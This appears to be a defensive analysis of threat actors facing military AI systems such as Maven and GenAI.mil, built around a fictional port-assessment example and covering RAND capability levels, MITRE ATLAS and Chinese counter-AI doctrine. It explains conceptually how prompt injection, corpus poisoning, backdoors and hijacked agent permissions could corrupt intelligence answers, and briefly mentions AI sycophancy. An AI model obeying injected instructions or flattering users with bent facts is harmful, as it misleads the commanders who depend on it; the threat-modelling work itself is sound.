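# Threat actor profiles for military AI systems used in intelligence analysis and decision support

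## The military AI systems at risk and the points where they can be attacked

A military decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses information and offers assessments or options to a human who decides. Armed forces have used such software since the 1970s. The early versions ran on intricate decision trees (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). Machine-learning models now pick out tanks in drone video, sift intercepted calls and emails, and draft briefings. A commander who relies on the output also relies on all the data the software took in, so an opponent who can reach that data has a new way to steal information from a headquarters, mislead it or cut off its intelligence.

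A threat actor is a person, group or state body that may deliberately attack a system. A threat actor profile is a dated, sourced description of what the actor wants, can do, can reach and will risk. Defenders write profiles because they cannot guard everything equally well, but a profile is of little use without a clear picture of the system under attack.

### Maven Smart System

The US military's main platform for intelligence and targeting is the Maven Smart System. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to troops in the field. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analytics company Palantir took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how people use the system. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target in live video.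 The user selects it, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all in one interface. The version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and now draws on more.

The number of Maven Smart System users has roughly doubled this year, from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Since 1 October the Marine Corps has been extending accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon. An unnamed source told Vincent that the expansion covers unclassified, secret and top secret versions (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

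Much of the growth followed the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon chief digital and AI officer whose office oversees Maven, puts the number at 13,000 in 38 days. Neither figure shows how many of these strikes were correct.

Accounts differ on how large a role language models played in this. According to The Decoder, The Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude, the language model then in Maven, as an add-on that helped other modules work together but did not itself recommend targets. Both accounts can be right, because Maven's older image-recognition and data-fusion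 parts could produce targets without a language model. The difference matters to an attacker because fooling an image classifier and planting text for a language model require different skills.

The platform now includes language models. Unpublished Palantir documents reviewed by CSIS describe one tool that works on documents a user uploads and another that gives assistants access to an organisation's information and tools. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon moved Maven off Anthropic's models after a contract dispute, and that Maven's users have since tried ChatGPT and Grok.

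### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

Maven serves operations, while GenAI.mil is a general AI service that the Pentagon built for more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. By June, 1.6 million people had used it, and in September it had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

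The Pentagon sorts its cloud services into "Impact Levels" by how sensitive their data may be. All three models on GenAI.mil are cleared for Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified material. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, lists planning, policy, logistics and administration among the uses of its version of ChatGPT. No single page of that material is secret, but a foreign intelligence service would learn a great deal about what a force is preparing to do from a few thousand pages together. Level 6 covers secret data, and Breaking Defense (2026) describes Level 7 as semi-official. Under the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, will deploy their AI at both levels.

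GenAI.mil is also a retrieval system, meaning a language model that first fetches passages from a store of documents, called the corpus, and then answers from them. *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), from the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, presents retrieval and a link to Google Search as protection against invented answers. Both do protect against them, but the link to Google Search also means that text anyone can publish may end up in an answer to an American officer. In June, CDAO began moving more than 50,000 defence policy documents into the service (CDAO, 2026).

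An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as searching databases, sending messages or running code. For example, an agent might check four calendars, find a free hour and send the invitations. The AI office counts hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, but one official complained to Vincent in September that on government systems "I can't build agents" and that the service could not work inside an email inbox. Access may vary, or the office may call any saved assistant an agent. The count does not show how many of these agents can reach anything outside the chat window, which defenders need to know.

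### Systems outside the United States

CSIS names NATO allies among Maven's users. The public record is thinner for other countries. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) write in *The Data Is the Target* that Russia, China and Israel have adopted decision-support systems for purposes from logistics to cyber operations. They cite press coverage of a Chinese system for planning mass air strikes, a Russian one meant to improve decisions at the front, and Lavender, an Israeli targeting system. They add that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases.

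The American company Clearview AI has offered Ukraine facial recognition and claims to have 10 billion face images, 2 billion of them from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues call that system's reliability unclear and complain that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without checking it. Most public information about military AI systems calls for the same caution, because it establishes that the systems exist but gives little evidence of how well they work or how anyone might get into them. American systems take up much of any account because the United States publishes more about them, so their prominence is not evidence that they are weaker.

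### One question, from collection to command

In this fictional example, analysts at the headquarters of a multinational force use an AI assistant. Most of its features have a published counterpart in Maven or GenAI.mil. It reads open web news, reports from partner countries and the headquarters' own classified holdings. Its agent can query databases and draft collection requests, the forms used to request a satellite pass or a drone flight, and a human approves each request before it goes out. One morning an analyst asks whether the port of Kessary has reopened to heavy cargo.

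The answer depends on **collection** that took place days earlier. A satellite photographed the quay, a partner's liaison officer wrote a report, and a local news site ran a story. An attacker can alter this material without touching a computer, by parking dummy cranes on the quay or paying for a false article. An attacker can also stop collection by jamming the sensor or knocking the news site offline, or learn something from how often drones pass over Kessary.

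During **ingestion**, software converts each item to a common format and labels it with a date, an origin and a classification. An intruder at this stage can read incoming reports, and an attacker can stop the queue by flooding it with junk files. More subtly, an intruder can change the labels, so that a rumour relabelled as a partner's report carries the partner's credibility from then on. The reliability of provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and who has handled it, therefore depends on how secure this step is.

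This kind of tampering is a form of poisoning, which means planting false or crafted data in the material a model is trained on or retrieves from. For example, someone who edits a wiki to overstate a clock tower's height by thirty metres poisons the data used by any chatbot that consults the wiki.

The next stage is **indexing**, in which the software cuts documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The index is tempting to steal because it gathers material that used to be in many separate systems. An attacker with permission to write to it can add a passage or, less visibly, delete one. If the attacker deletes the liaison officer's accurate report, the index has nothing to contradict the false news story. Damage to the whole index stops the system from answering any questions.

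In **retrieval**, the software also converts the analyst's question into numbers and fetches only the few passages that lie closest to it. Even in a corpus of millions of genuine documents, a planted article therefore only has to rank near the top for one question about one port, and it faces little competition because few people write about Kessary. Anyone who can delay or block the search leaves the model with nothing to work from. If the assistant uses a web search engine, it sends out some version of the analyst's question, and anyone who can watch those searches learns what the headquarters is interested in.

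**The model's answer** is the next point of attack. The model receives the question and the fetched passages as a single run of text, and it cannot reliably tell evidence from instructions. In indirect prompt injection, someone exploits this by hiding instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Unlike poisoning, which corrupts the facts a model repeats, injection takes over the model's behaviour. For example, a recipe page might contain white text on a white background telling any AI that reads it to recommend extra garlic. A cook who asks for a summary of the recipe then gets advice about garlic.

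A backdoor is hidden behaviour inside a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a translation program might work correctly until a text contains a particular word, then produce unrelated output. Ordinary testing will miss the backdoor unless a test happens to include the trigger.

Anyone who runs the servers at this step, or has broken into them, can read the question together with the classified passages and can also switch the model off. A shutdown can happen without an enemy's involvement. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Vincent that depending on a single company's model had been a mistake.

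Because the passages on Kessary disagree, the agent queries a shipping database and drafts a request for a drone flight. Before this step, an injected instruction could only have corrupted a paragraph of the agent's output. Now it could use the agent's permissions to pull records the analyst never asked for, point the drone at the wrong quay, or run so many queries that the database stalls. Human approval of the flight request helps prevent misuse of the drone but doesn't restrict the queries.

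**The analyst** is supposed to catch these problems, but a busy analyst may not open the sources behind a fluent answer. Wood and colleagues list automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's suggestion, among the common objections to decision-support systems. An attacker with the analyst's password can also read old questions and uploads, edit a draft, or lock the account before a deadline.

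**The commander** gets one line in a briefing, "Kessary is open," without the passages and doubts behind it. Defense One describes a similar chain in targeting. After a commander's request, intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike. A specialist then matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises, planners write the war plan, and operations staff issue orders to aircrews. Staff at each later stage could catch a mistake in the database, but they may also assume that somebody earlier checked. A spy at the commander's end of the chain can read the commander's intentions directly, and a saboteur needs only to make the assistant fail when the commander has to decide.

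### Four kinds of harm

An attack at any of these points can do four different things to a headquarters. Actors differ in which of them they want.

*Stolen secrets* are the most familiar risk, and with an AI assistant they include the questions users ask. Ten queries in a week about the depth of Kessary's harbour, its cranes and the road inland would reveal a planned landing more plainly than most documents. Michael Aaron Cody's opinion piece *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026) cites research in which users often disclosed more to conversational software than to other people or to questionnaires. Cody worries that daily use of GenAI.mil will wear down habits of secrecy. The piece is a forecast and identifies no breach, but the stored questions, files and projects already exist and would be useful to a thief.

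*False assessments* can kill even when no attacker is involved. On the first day of the Iran war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed about 175 people. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door and had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change. Defense One infers that Maven let targeting outpace checking, which is plausible, though an out-of-date record could have led to the same strike at a slower pace. Either way, one wrong entry in a trusted database can lead to a missile strike, and an attacker able to write such an entry would not need to defeat anything downstream.

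*Loss of service* does more harm as the alternatives disappear. Stanley has said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. A headquarters with only 20 trained people could not return to the older method if it lost Maven. Spare computing power is also short. Mazol calls secure computing one of the department's biggest challenges, so if an intrusion or a physical strike closed a data centre, the lost capacity would be hard to replace.

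*Loss of trust in sound output* is the easiest harm to cause. A convincing claim to have poisoned the corpus, together with one visible error, might persuade a staff to recheck everything by hand, even if the attacker never got in. The staff would then lose the speed it bought the system for. Offices that rely most on AI have the most to lose. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring in a product unless they have run it through AI at least once. If that office came to suspect its assistant, it could use good provenance records to separate the bad passages from the rest. Without them, it could not tell a stale record from a planted one and would have reason to doubt every answer that drew on the same store.

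## What a threat actor profile contains and how it is built

The headquarters that asked about Kessary must consider four kinds of harm and eight stages at which someone could cause them. A good profile lets the headquarters' defenders identify which of these harms a particular actor wants to cause, which stages that actor can reach, and how confident they can be in each judgment.

An early American scheme split a threat into the adversary's intent and its capabilities. It appeared in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, a 2013 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. Those two categories are too few for an AI assistant that reads material from dozens of outside sources, because the threat also depends heavily on what an actor can already reach and how long it will wait. A fuller profile has six parts: aims, capability,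 access, patience, tolerance of exposure, and confidence in each judgement.

### The six parts

Aims come first because they change with circumstances. Suppose a hostile state holds Kessary and fears a landing. In peacetime, its intelligence service gains most by reading the analysts' questions without altering the assistant's answers, since one odd answer could start a search for the intruder. On the morning of the landing, its army would rather the assistant gave a false answer or none. A profile that lists this state's aim as "espionage" would be wrong that day, when its accuracy matters most.

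Capability covers an actor's staff, money, tools and skills, including skills other than hacking. For example, to plant a believable story about Kessary's harbour, someone has to write like a local reporter and know what a gantry crane looks like.

Access is whatever the actor can reach before the operation begins. It is unusual for retrieval systems because their corpus mixes material that anyone can influence with material that almost nobody can. A student with a website may be able to get a page into the open-web part of the corpus but cannot alter a partner country's reports, which a clerk in that partner's liaison office might be able to change quickly.

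The Defense Science Board used a Cold War example to illustrate patience. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen IBM typewriters with a Soviet device hidden inside reached the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad. The device transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. Soviet agents had fitted it while the machines passed through customs, so the operation relied on access as well as patience. The Americans learned of it only from a friendly intelligence service, and about 25 engineers with X-ray equipment, working six days a week, then needed months to find and understand it. An actor this patient could run an accurate local news site for years before publishing a single false story.

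Tolerance of exposure is how willing the actor is to risk being caught. A spy service with a well-placed source has very little tolerance, while a hacktivist may want the publicity, and a state already at war has little left to lose from being caught. This tolerance affects the actor's choice of both method and target. The Defense Science Board observed that the strongest actors use the simplest method that will work, which keeps their best techniques secret and lets them hide among ordinary attacks.

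An analyst assesses confidence separately for each of the other five parts. The analyst may be nearly certain that a service can break into a partner's network but only be guessing about whether it wants to. Each entry should therefore have a date, a confidence grade and a basis, which should state whether the actor announced the information, somebody observed it, or the analyst inferred it. An entry for the service in Kessary might read: "Wants to see the headquarters' queries. Inferred, moderate confidence, from its theft of a partner's search logs in March." If a reader learns in June that criminals stole those logs, the stated basis makes it easy to identify this entry as one to remove.

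### Why capability alone predicts little

Security analysts traditionally calculate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact, so if any factor is zero, the risk is zero. The same reasoning applies to threat, because an attack needs an actor who wants to carry it out, can reach the system and has the skill to succeed.

The following figures are invented and cover one year. An allied country's cyber command has a 1 per cent chance of trying to attack the assistant, a 50 per cent chance of reaching it and a 90 per cent chance of success once it does. Multiplied together, these give a 0.45 per cent chance of a successful attack. A resentful clerk at the headquarters has a 50 per cent chance of trying, a 90 per cent chance of having the necessary access and a 20 per cent chance of success with that access, which gives 9 per cent. A successful attack by the clerk is therefore twenty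 times as likely, although a ranking by skill alone would put the cyber command first.

Guru, Moix and Klein, who work at Anthropic, added the factors in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) instead of multiplying them because they wanted to know which misuse of the company's Claude models deserved attention. They give the example of an inexperienced user who produces a self-spreading attack program by accident. Multiplication would score this case at zero because the user intended no harm, but the company would certainly want to look at it. Addition keeps such a case visible, but the score no longer predicts whether an attack will succeed. A headquarters deciding whom to guard against needs that prediction, so it should multiply the factors.

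The profile of a state with no current quarrel should still cover its capability, because a government can change its aims in a week but needs years to assemble a team that can build the equivalent of those typewriters.

### From six tiers to five levels

The Defense Science Board sorted attackers into six tiers by ability. Attackers in Tiers I and II use flaws that others have already found. Those in Tiers III and IV discover new flaws, and Tier IV attackers do so in large, well-funded teams. Attackers in Tiers V and VI create flaws in sound products, for example by altering hardware before delivery. Only those in Tier VI can combine such attacks with spies, bribery and physical access in many operations at once. In 2013 the board thought only a few countries, among them the United States, China and Russia, had reached the top two tiers.

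The American research institute RAND published a newer scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It has five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, with rough figures for each.

| Level | Staff | Time | Budget | What the operation starts with | Typical source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
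| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
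| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The top few priorities of the strongest states |

The levels describe operations, not the actors who carry them out. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 operations a year at OC4, but only a handful at OC5. "China is OC5" is therefore a poor entry for a profile. It is more useful to ask whether China would direct one of its few OC5 operations at this headquarters. An assistant that helps plan a landing might be such a target for a few weeks.

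OC3 awkwardly combines a criminal gang of ten professionals with no inside access and a disgruntled employee who has access but may have no technical skill. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, but acknowledged that the defences only partly overlap. For the Kessary assistant they hardly overlap. Good patching may stop the gang, but not an analyst who is already allowed to edit the corpus. Defenders who use the scale should profile the two actors separately.

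### How RAND's experts arrived at their scores

The 2024 report is about the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief needs to run a copy. RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories that range from stolen passwords to armed break-ins. It interviewed 32 people: six government security specialists, six from the security industry, 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats.

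These experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each level. The score reflects how likely it is that one operation at that level could carry out the attack against an average technology company with basic security. It accounts for whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk, so it partly reflects motive even though it looks like a measure of skill. RAND then showed the experts its draft scores, collected their objections and held workshops. It describes the final scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors.

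The experts rated eight vectors as infeasible for actors up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, which gives defenders some idea of what they can ignore if no state is targeting them. But the experts agreed much less about strong attackers than about weak ones, so the scores are least certain for the actors that a military headquarters most needs to understand.

RAND returned to the method two years later to study how companies could protect the techniques and know-how behind their models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept 38 vectors from the earlier work, some heavily revised, and added six, including looking over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of an employee in conversation, and learning them from a former employee. Twenty experts took part in the exercise in May 2025, ten at a workshop in San Francisco and ten by worksheet,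 and eight experts gave longer interviews.

They worried most about attacks through people. They rated human-intelligence routes, such as bribery, extortion, planted job candidates and loose talk, as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5. Listening to an engineer talk at a conference bar, for example, takes no skill. They also gave leaked passwords, badly configured systems and poisoned open-source software high scores for amateurs, because these routes depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

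The finding is plausible for a headquarters, but it should be given somewhat less weight there. Each expert answered yes or no for each vector, and the researchers combined these answers into a five-point scale. A high score may therefore mean that nearly everyone thought a vector was feasible, not that anyone thought it was easy. The imagined victims were also AI companies, where researchers talk freely, travel and work from home, while officers with security clearances work under stricter rules. But an officer can give away more in a single sentence than most engineers can, and asking "Why does everyone keep asking about Kessary?" might be enough to reveal something sensitive.

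The experts' careers also influenced their answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that some participants from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential against states. The resulting profile therefore depends on which experts are asked.

Both reports are about theft, which is a larger gap for military purposes. The 2024 list leaves out poisoned training data and most prompt injection, and the 2026 list includes poisoning only as a way to smuggle secrets out. RAND's levels show how much effort an actor could put into corrupting an assessment of Kessary, but nobody has scored how likely that effort would be to succeed.

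### How ATLAS records techniques

ATLAS is the best public catalogue of attacks on the AI itself. It is published by MITRE, an American non-profit that also maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. Both separate tactics (the attacker's goal at a given stage) from techniques (the ways of reaching that goal). Both also list mitigations, and ATLAS includes case studies of attacks on AI systems.

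In September 2025, MITRE ATLAS contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. Several techniques new to that edition apply directly to retrieval systems and agents, including taking data out of a retrieval database, searching such a database for passwords, poisoning an agent's memory and smuggling data out through an agent's own tools. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from the phase of work that ended in April. MITRE now issues updates every month.

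Each technique also has a label for the strength of the evidence behind it, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system, and "realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real incident. Users can now filter the catalogue by these labels, so a defender with little time can look at realized techniques first.

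Starting with the techniques labelled "realized" in ATLAS is sensible, but relying on them alone is risky. A technique gets that label when someone notices an attack and reports it, so quiet attacks on governments are less likely to be counted than noisy attacks on companies. The label also doesn't identify who could use the technique against a military system. ATT&CK has entries for 182 attacker groups, but the 2025 inventory of ATLAS lists none. Defenders therefore have to work out for themselves which ATLAS techniques fit the aims and access described in an actor's profile.

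Mapping can also show where to intervene. In February, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques on which attackers rely. If several actors must use the same technique, a defence against it works even when the profile names the wrong actor.

### What each kind of evidence is worth

Doctrine and articles in military journals show aims most directly, but readers easily read too much into them. Some of the frankest examples are American. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly poison the data behind Chinese and Russian military AI. This would aim to make the enemy's systems misidentify American equipment and, beyond that, to make commanders distrust their own systems. Conti thinks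 using a compromised engineer on the other side would be the hardest and riskiest method but the most likely to succeed. Conti accepts that rivals are developing the same weapon to use against the United States.

The law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen had already concluded in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, based on their chapter in a 2024 book, that carefully designed sabotage of China's AI data need not break international law, though some versions could amount to illegal coercion. They added that they were "not advocating" such sabotage.

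An analyst in Beijing could use both articles in a profile of the United States, but it would go too far to write under aims that American officers intend to corrupt Chinese targeting systems. Conti was a graduate student at the Army's law school when the article appeared, and it carries the usual notice that the views are the author's own. American analysts know that a student officer's article is weak evidence of Pentagon plans, and they should remember this when they read one by a Chinese or Russian major. Such articles are good evidence that an idea is in circulation, much weaker evidence that anyone has approved it, and no evidence that it works.

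Procurement records can help analysts distinguish an actor's plans from its ideas. A tender for software that produces decoy images shows that some office had a budget and a deadline. But the tender may have been for a research project that failed, and the most sensitive purchases don't appear in public records.

Incident reports show what actors have done, but only in operations that were detected. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A profile built only from known incidents will therefore underrate the strongest actors. It will also underrate how patient actors can be, since the longest operations are the ones defenders were slowest to notice.

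AI companies now supply another kind of record. When an intruder plans an attack with a chatbot, the company can see the questions and failed attempts, which the victim never sees, as well as the finished tool. But each company sees only its own customers and can describe only those it has caught. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. A count of those cases by country would be a poor guide to how active each country is, because it would include only the operations Anthropic found and chose to publish.

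Experiments can establish how often an attack works under known conditions, which an incident report seldom can, but they cannot show that any actor intends to try it. Expert judgement fills the remaining gaps, but it has the weaknesses already seen in RAND's scores.

Nearly all of this public evidence concerns actors who use AI, and very little shows anyone attacking a military AI system. Anthropic's September report covers seven areas of harm: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. Distillation targets commercial AI systems, not military ones. Anthropic also mentions opportunistic attackers who use prompt injection against OpenClaw installations, which is probably the closest public parallel to an attack on the Kessary assistant.

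An actor's use of AI still supports some inferences. What an actor steals with the help of AI is good evidence of what it wants, and a group that takes mail from defence ministries would presumably also like to read a headquarters' queries to its AI system. A group that runs its own agents has learned how tools, memory and permissions fit together, and some of this knowledge should help it attack other agents. Stolen accounts may also give it access to the sources that feed a military corpus. None of this shows that the group attacks AI systems or intends to corrupt that corpus.

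### Has AI levelled skill?

According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, investigators have long treated a sophisticated operation as a sign of state involvement and a crude one as a sign of an amateur or petty criminal. If AI now gives everyone the same skills, much of the traditional profile is useless.

Anthropic's September report covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026, in which a hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator all ran campaigns against many victims. Anthropic says each campaign would have required many skilled people a year earlier, and concludes that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation." In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the work, while humans chose the targets and reviewed what was stolen.

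Guru and colleagues had reached a similar view in June from a larger sample. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched 13,873 observed actions to techniques in ATT&CK. They scored each account from 0 to 100 by combining the actor's profile, the help the model gave and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

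Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score, at 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8 per cent of the variation. The correlation for the number of techniques an actor used was similar, at 0.27. The median account used 16 techniques, a range that Guru and colleagues think might have pointed to a well-resourced group five years ago. The one operation with the maximum score of 100 used 30, fewer than some low-risk accounts. It stood out because its operators had built a system in which an AI agent linked the stages of an attack and made decisions along the way. In June ATT&CK had no category for this kind of orchestration. MITRE has since begun to address this, and its *Updates* (2026) list new AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques in the October edition.

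The results are strong evidence that skill no longer separates the accounts Anthropic catches, but weaker evidence about attacks on a classified network. The score measures how worrying a case of AI misuse is, so an expert who breaks into a ministry by hand and asks Claude only to translate a file might score low. Anthropic also chose the 832 accounts because it had enough detail about them, and the most careful actors leave the least detail. Most of the accounts used AI to prepare attacks. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading between computers inside a network. An intruder would need to do this to get from a partner's mail server to the index of the Kessary assistant. The 54 accounts also had a higher average risk score, 56.4 against 46.8 for the whole sample, so the danger seems to be growing among accounts that use AI for lateral movement.

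An attack's sophistication was only ever partial evidence of who carried it out. The Defense Science Board had pointed out that strong actors prefer simple methods, so a crude attack never ruled out a state. The board also warned that states might lend their tools to criminal proxies. AI has mainly weakened the assumption that a complex attack rules out a small group.

The other parts of the profile have held up better. In Anthropic's own cases, actors with similar tools still had different goals. The espionage operator collected government and military mail, while the extortion crews took customer records and threatened to publish them. Their patience also differed, since one criminal breach went from first access to mass theft within hours. Tolerance of exposure may be changing, though. The espionage operator used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it,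 and an actor who can replace its tools that easily has less reason to fear discovery.

RAND's scale can accommodate much of this change because it defines each level by comparison. An OC3 operation is roughly as capable as ten professionals working for several months, even if fewer people carry it out. If one person with a set of AI agents can do the same work, that person belongs at OC3, and the "typical source" column of the table needs revising. The upper levels are harder to reach this way because a language model can write attack code for a lone hacker but can't provide legal cover, a tap on a national telephone network or an officer who has spent ten years inside the target.

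Suppose the headquarters finds a false article about Kessary in its corpus, well written and in fluent local dialect. Five years ago the dialect might have pointed to a state with good linguists, but now it is little help in identifying the author. The investigators would learn more by asking who gains if the force believes the port is open, who could have put the article where the assistant would find it, and when the website began publishing.

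## China: doctrine for defeating an opponent's AI, and large-scale espionage

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have written openly about how to defeat an opponent's AI. They call this counter-AI operations, meaning military action to deceive, degrade or destroy an enemy's AI systems. American officials also accuse Chinese state hackers of spending years inside US networks. The PLA articles only describe plans, and although the intrusions happened, the public record does not show that they reached a military AI system. Any profile of China's threat to these systems therefore has to rely partly on inference.

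### Data, algorithms and computing power

The main statement of the idea, by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie, appeared on 20 May 2025 in PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper. Morris, Gao and Wei (2025), in *PLA Watch #5*, describe it as a call to prepare for adversaries, such as the United States, that will rely heavily on AI. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, the scheme targets data, algorithms and computing power. On this view, the most reliable way to "break intelligence" is to hit all three at once.

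Attacks on data change what the enemy's system takes in. A unit can coat a vehicle so that it looks different to radar, heat sensors and cameras, or fit emitters that imitate another vehicle, including its engine vibration. It can also feed junk or corrupted examples into the enemy's data pipeline.

Attacks on algorithms exploit weaknesses in the model itself, through logic tricks, specially crafted inputs and interference with "reward" signals. An AI that learns from rewards repeats whatever earned it a high score, so an opponent who corrupts the score can send it on a fruitless search.

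Attacks on computing power can be "hard-kill" (missiles or cyberattacks against data centres and their links) or "soft-kill" (flooding the battlefield with electromagnetic noise to use up scarce processing time). The categories overlap in Chinese usage. In a 2024 study, PLA researchers also counted polluted data, backdoors and adversarial inputs as soft-kill methods.

Most of these methods suit sensors better than text. Dummy cranes on the quay at Kessary would fit the Chinese scheme perfectly, and junk files that clog the headquarters' ingestion queue would fit it fairly well. The scheme's general references to poisoned data and crafted inputs at most imply a false news story written for a retrieval system, or an instruction hidden in a web page for an agent to obey. Writing an article that a search index will rank first also takes different skills from fooling a radar.

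Chinese officers had these worries years before the three-part scheme. A writer in PLA Daily (2020) warned that algorithms built on big data were still fragile against poisoned data, and treated breaking into a potential enemy's systems as a normal part of war. Another, in PLA Daily (2021), used the deception before the Normandy landings as an example. The Allies sent two reconnaissance aircraft over Calais for every one over Normandy, and dropped two tonnes of bombs on Calais for every tonne on Normandy. A model trained to find an enemy's main effort by counting flights and bombs would wrongly expect the landing at Calais, as the Germans did. The writer expected such deception to spread from people to machines, in peacetime as well as in war. But both articles mainly warned Chinese readers about the weaknesses of their own systems, so they show fear of such attacks at least as clearly as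 any intention to carry them out.

### Decoys at Zhurihe, and officers who overrule the machine

Defense One describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, in which a Blue Force shelled a Red Force's artillery and seemed to destroy it in waves. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units. The Red commander had scattered decoy guns over the range, along with what he called "professional stand-ins", which gave off the signatures of real units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting selected the decoys as targets, and Blue revealed its guns' positions when it fired at them.

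The exercise illustrates how a false target can do more than waste ammunition, but it is weak evidence of how well decoys would work against American systems. The account gives no date, and Blue's targeting software was presumably Chinese. There is also no comparison with a Blue Force that had no AI, which matters because dummy guns have fooled human gunners too.

Other drills suggest that Zhurihe was not an isolated case. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets in its training and made pilots tell them apart. Chinese companies now sell such decoys, including a full-size inflatable radar vehicle with remote-controlled moving parts.

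The PLA also wants its commanders to know when to distrust their own AI. In April 2025 a PLA Daily writer warned that officers could become dependent on AI and amplify the biases in its training data. The writer proposed adding deception to simulations and holding war games in which officers practise spotting bad advice and overriding it. Instructors could then see when an officer overruled a wrong algorithm and ask why. Liu, in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reports a similar warning in the newspaper about AI that bends the facts to suit its user's views.

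Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number that explicitly gave the human commander final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of that rise came from growth in the newspaper's AI coverage, from 967 articles to 2,513. The share of AI articles that affirmed the commander's authority rose from about 4.7 to 6.1 per cent.

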